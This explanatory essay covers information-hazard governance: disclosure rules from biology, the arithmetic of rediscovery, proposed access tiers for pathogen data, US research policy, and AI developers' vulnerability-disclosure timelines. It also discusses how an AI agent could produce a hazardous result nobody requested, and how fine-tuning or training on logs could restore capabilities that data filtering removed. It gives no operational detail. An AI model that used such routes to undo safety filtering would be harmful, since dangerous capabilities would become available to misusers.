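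Drawing attention to a hazard can cause harm even when it reveals nothing new. Lewis and colleagues recount that when Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that they thought the weapons useful and began its own programme. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start one too. A developer that publishes an exact list of the subjects it filters takes a similar risk on a smaller scale. It could instead describe the filter in broad terms and show the list only to people who need to check it.

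### Three rules from biology

Lewis and colleagues propose three rules for scientists. The first is to anticipate the hazard before doing the work. Deciding early is easier because nobody has a finished paper to give up yet. They suggest asking how much harm the information would make possible beyond what widely available information already allows, and whether it could replace something a malicious actor lacks, such as money or equipment. They also treat uncertainty about the danger as a reason for caution, since underestimating a hazard is usually worse than overestimating it.

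This rule affects how AI developers test their models. Asking a model to derive a hazardous result would show whether it can, but a successful test would also create the result. Harmless proxies, like the biology questions in the filtering experiments, avoid this problem but give a less direct answer.

The second rule is to compare how much the information would help good and bad actors. Lewis and colleagues apply it to two of the historical cases. They lean towards at least limited disclosure of the supposed new botulinum toxin, because the worst they expected was a terror weapon that would be hard to spread widely, and openness would have sped up work on a treatment. They think the argument for raising the alarm about the mousepox result has to be stronger, because the worst case was the release of a smallpox virus that vaccines couldn't stop.

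The comparison also depends on who the bad actors are. Suppose five sophisticated actors want a result, and each has a 90% chance of working it out alone. Publication then gives it to only 0.5 more actors on average. If a thousand unskilled actors want the result and each has a 2% chance, publication gives it to 980 more on average. This explains Lewis and colleagues' advice to share easily rediscovered results only when the likely misusers are few and skilled. The judgement can also go out of date, because filtering lowers the chance that an unskilled actor will rediscover a result, and each stronger model raises it again.

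The third rule is to disclose information in the way that most disadvantages bad actors. Scientists can check who gets access, avoid pointing out how someone could misuse a finding, or write in jargon that only professionals easily follow. Lewis and colleagues warn that these measures may stop working as science becomes more accessible. Jargon is probably the weakest now, because a language model can explain it to anyone.

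Some results cannot be disclosed safely in any form. Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the bad actors in the H5N1 dispute. Publication then helps people who would misuse the research, while secrecy helps the natural virus.

### "Someone will publish it anyway"

Researchers often defend publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. In February 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the largest versions of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. They concluded that holding the model back was futile.

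Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ignore whether other researchers are likely to publish the same result. They should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, not what difference their own paper makes. Attackers' ability to discover the result themselves still counts, because no decision by researchers would change it.

Suppose ten laboratories will reach the same hazardous result, one every three months, and an outsider who publishes everything will reach it three months after the tenth. If all ten laboratories stay silent, they delay publication by 30 months. If the first stays silent but the second publishes, the delay is only three months, which may seem too little to justify giving up a paper. When each laboratory considers only its own three months, they all publish, and the field loses the whole 30-month delay.

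The reply works when the other likely publishers belong to the same field and might accept the same rule, because "someone will publish it anyway" is then partly a prediction about colleagues who are making the same excuse. It is much weaker when one of them rejects the rule. If the fourth laboratory publishes regardless, silence from the first three gains nine months and silence from the other six gains nothing. The reply also fails if the result is already public, which Joliot-Curie's group told Szilard's circle was the case in 1939. Silence then withholds little from attackers and may slow defenders.

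Publishing now can do harm even when someone else is certain to publish later. A nine-month delay may be enough time to prepare a defence, and a careful group can leave out details that a careless one would print. Someone who expects a rival to publish could spend the time warning the people who need to prepare.

### Whom a norm can reach

A norm about disclosure lengthens the expected wait before a release, 1/(nλp), by lowering p, the chance that someone who derives the result releases it. It doesn't change λ, the rate of derivation, because people can derive a result just as fast if they intend to keep it secret. Only a decision not to do the work, which the first rule may recommend, lowers λ.

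How much a norm lowers p depends on who accepts it. In the invented example, 300 capable actors each had a 5% chance of releasing the result, and the expected wait was eight months. If 270 of them adopt a norm and never release anything, and the other 30 don't change, the expected wait grows to nearly seven years. But if the 5% were instead an average across 30 actors who release half of what they find and 270 who never release anything, persuading the 270 to adopt the norm would not lengthen the wait.

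A collective decision may not stop someone who rejects it, as an incident in New Zealand shows. In an essay on information hazards in biology, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish recount that the government refused to approve a rabbit virus for pest control. The virus began to spread anyway in 1997, and the authorities believe that farmers smuggled it in and released it on purpose.

Filters and norms partly make up for each other's gaps. A filter mainly hinders people without training, who are unlikely to know or care about a profession's rules. It does little to hinder specialists, but their colleagues, employers and journals can hold them to a norm. Together, filters and norms could lower both n and p. Neither has much effect on a government that wants the result for itself.

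### What secrecy costs

Withholding a result can slow down people working on a defence, and it can leave errors uncorrected, as happened with the supposed new botulinum toxin. Crawford and colleagues add that secrecy can let dangerous work continue. In 1972 a graduate student in the biologist Paul Berg's laboratory mentioned a plan to use a virus to put bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. Another scientist who heard of the plan reminded Berg that the virus caused tumours in small animals. Berg's group had not fully thought through this danger, and nobody outside the group could have raised it if the plan had been kept strictly secret.

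Imposing secrecy late can draw attention to a result, just as removing a post can. Lewis and colleagues add that a public dispute over a paper shows bad actors which approaches experts fear most and gives notoriety or citations to scientists who want them.

A norm of secrecy is also hard to question. Crawford and colleagues complain that people can end a discussion by calling something an "info hazard" without giving reasons, since the reasons may themselves be hazardous. Others then can't tell a well-founded warning from a mistaken or self-serving one. Lewis and colleagues quote a commentary on the botulinum case that calls it unethical to hold back research competitors for personal or commercial motives. AI companies face the same conflict of interest, because keeping a result secret may protect both the public and the company's lead over its rivals. An independent reviewer bound to confidentiality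 could check the reasons without publishing them.

### Withheld files and controlled data

Researchers who filter pretraining data have had to decide what to do with the hazardous material they collect. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents their filter removed. Most of these came from sources that others could also search, but an attacker would still have to repeat the sorting. Withholding the documents also means that outsiders can't fully check what the filter removed, including how much of it was harmless biology.

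Users must register to download the documents behind WMDP's biology questions. Registration discourages casual downloads and leaves a record of who has the files, but it doesn't stop a registered user from copying them. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) similarly quotes Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security as saying that legitimate researchers should have access to biological data that needs controlling, but that nobody should post it where people can download it anonymously. She also says that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data to exclude, so some guess.

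Pannu and other researchers have proposed such guidance in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), which sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by what an AI model could learn from them.

| Level | Data, in outline | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
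| 2 | Traits of animal viruses, such as which species they infect | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | Traits of human viruses, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than known natural ones | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would work inside a secure computing environment. They would bring their programs to the data, and only checked results could leave. The operators could also forbid anyone from removing the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data.

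The proposal addresses a weakness of filtering. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect complex organisms out of its training data, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Some of the proposal's authors then fine-tuned it on human viruses, and it became better at predicting others it hadn't seen. A filtered open-weight model is safer to release if access to the data for such fine-tuning stays controlled.

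Bloomfield and colleagues would apply the controls only to new data, so data already on the web would stay there. They also assume that a model needs particular kinds of data to learn dangerous skills, but acknowledge that some models predict from genetic sequences alone how well viruses thrive. The levels would need revision if models can generalise that far. The proposal covers laboratory data, not written methods, so a derived result posted as a few paragraphs of text might not fall under any level.

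Restrictions would also do the most harm during an outbreak, when many laboratories need the same data at once. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for pathogens causing a significant outbreak. Someone would have to decide this within days, when the reasons to worry about misuse would also be strongest.

### American rules on dangerous biology

The United States has been replacing its rules on hazardous biology since an executive order in May 2025. *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from NIH, the country's main funder of medical research, lists steps taken in May and June 2025, including the suspension of some research. In July 2026 the government issued the full policy (United States Government, 2026), which replaces the 2024 rules on research that people could misuse.

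The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. An independent body must review projects that might meet this definition. The policy counts information hazards among the possible consequences, and scientists must consider informational risks before they apply for funding. This requirement is close to the first rule of Lewis and colleagues. If work already under way may meet the definition, the lead scientist must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that violates the policy can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

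The rules on publication are much weaker. A plan to reduce a project's risks can include warning a journal before submitting a paper, but journals only "could consider" a stricter review. The policy therefore does more to reduce how often hazardous results are derived than to reduce the chance that they are released.

The policy also leaves out most of what an AI model would do alone, because it does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign entity on a government list of concerns takes part. It does apply when someone proposes to make such an agent in a laboratory. It strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures but does not require them to. A private company whose model worked out a hazardous result in text would therefore usually have no duty under this policy to stop, report the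 result or keep it secret. The government plans to convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

The policy replaces lists of specific agents with a broader judgement of risk, and scientists disagree about whether that helps. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the vague wording will cause confusion. Bloomfield and colleagues want objective categories for data because earlier rules left non-experts to apply uncertain standards, but Lewis and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw a clear line around risky biology. A fixed list is easy to apply but likely to miss a new kind of result, which is also the main weakness of a keyword filter.

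### Software flaws that models find

AI companies have more specific rules for one kind of derived result, unknown flaws in other people's software. Their models now find many of these flaws, and each is useful to attackers until someone repairs it. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) requires a security engineer to review every flaw that an automated system finds before the company reports it. OpenAI then tells the software's maker privately, sets no fixed deadline, and usually publishes only with the maker's consent.

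Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also provides for human review and private notice, but with deadlines. Once a fix is available, the company generally waits before publishing full technical details so that users have time to install the fix.

In November 2026 Anthropic shortened these periods. From January 2027 it will normally publish serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90, and others after 45. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old deadline was based on the assumption that two people would rarely find the same flaw independently. The company now sees this happen more often as models improve. Google will also shorten its disclosure window, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Arghire's *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day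 Disclosure Deadline* (2026).

An invented example shows why rediscovery matters. Suppose someone else once had a 10% chance of finding a given flaw within 90 days. If better models make rediscovery ten times as frequent, that chance rises to 65%, though it is only 30% within the first 30 days. Keeping the flaw secret for three months would then mostly hide it from users who could protect themselves, while attackers would have a good chance of finding it.

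But a short deadline helps only if repairs keep up. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of repairs for only 629 of the flaws, about 12%. Some reports were probably recent, and the company may not hear of every repair. Still, Anthropic says it has not yet published some serious flaws that passed the old 90-day deadline, and it is giving those projects another 30 days.

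These policies don't carry over easily to other hazards. A software flaw usually has a maintainer who can be told about it and repair it, but human biology has no equivalent. Publishing a hazardous biological result after 30 days would be reckless if no defence could be ready by then. More frequent rediscovery makes secrecy less effective for such results too, but it doesn't make publication more useful.

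### When an agent derives something nobody asked for

The norms described so far depend on someone knowing that they have a hazardous result. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to find a cheaper preservative for paint. During an overnight run, the agent works out something dangerous that is unrelated to the request. The employee who set the task reads only a one-page summary, and the result stays in a log that nobody opens.

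The employee could hardly have anticipated this and might not recognise the result. Dividing the work among several agents makes the result even harder to notice. Crawford and colleagues warn that decent people who each do a small part of a project may not realise they are producing something harmful. With a team of agents, perhaps no person has seen even one part in full.

The log can still spread if the agent saves its work in a folder that the company shares with contractors, or if the employee publishes the whole conversation to show off the preservative. If the company's settings make 2% of its logs public, p is at least 2% even if every employee accepts a norm of secrecy, so default settings then matter more than anyone's judgement about disclosure.

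The duty should therefore fall first on whoever can find the result and control the log. For a hosted model, that is usually the developer, which can run classifiers over far more text than people could read and employs specialists who can assess what the classifiers flag. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't see its users' logs, so the duty has to fall on the organisation running the agent. If that organisation is a paint company, for example, it may have no one who can find and assess such results, and would need somewhere to send a suspicious log in confidence.

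The disclosure policies of OpenAI and Anthropic set out how to report a software flaw to outsiders, but not who may read the log of the run in which a model found it, or whether the company may later train on that log. The companies may have other internal rules that cover these logs.

Sometimes the first person to read a model's finding works outside the company. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a service that sends flaw reports to software projects without human review. Projects have to opt in, so their maintainers knowingly agree to check the reports. Someone who receives a hazardous result by accident has not agreed to do this and may not know how to handle it.

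Sharing findings more widely can also be the right choice. Anthropic's partners asked for confidentiality agreements covering the flaws that its Mythos model found. According to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*, Anthropic later changed the agreements so that partners could share important findings with other defenders. Always keeping such findings secret would have left those defenders exposed.

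Developers should decide separately whether to train on an agent's logs, because logs that are safe to keep in a locked archive may be unsafe to train on. Training on them, like training on a teacher model's answers, could restore what a filter removed. The developer could hold new logs out of training until it has run the same filter over them, and have specialists review unfamiliar results that the filter might miss. Logs that contain a hazardous result would stay out of training permanently.

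The developer would also have to decide whether to keep those logs. Defenders may need them to understand the danger, but any stored copy could be stolen. Scanning also reduces customers' privacy, since the logs may contain medical questions or trade secrets. Some customers will prefer a provider that doesn't scan logs, or will run an open-weight model on their own machines, where the developer can't check anything.
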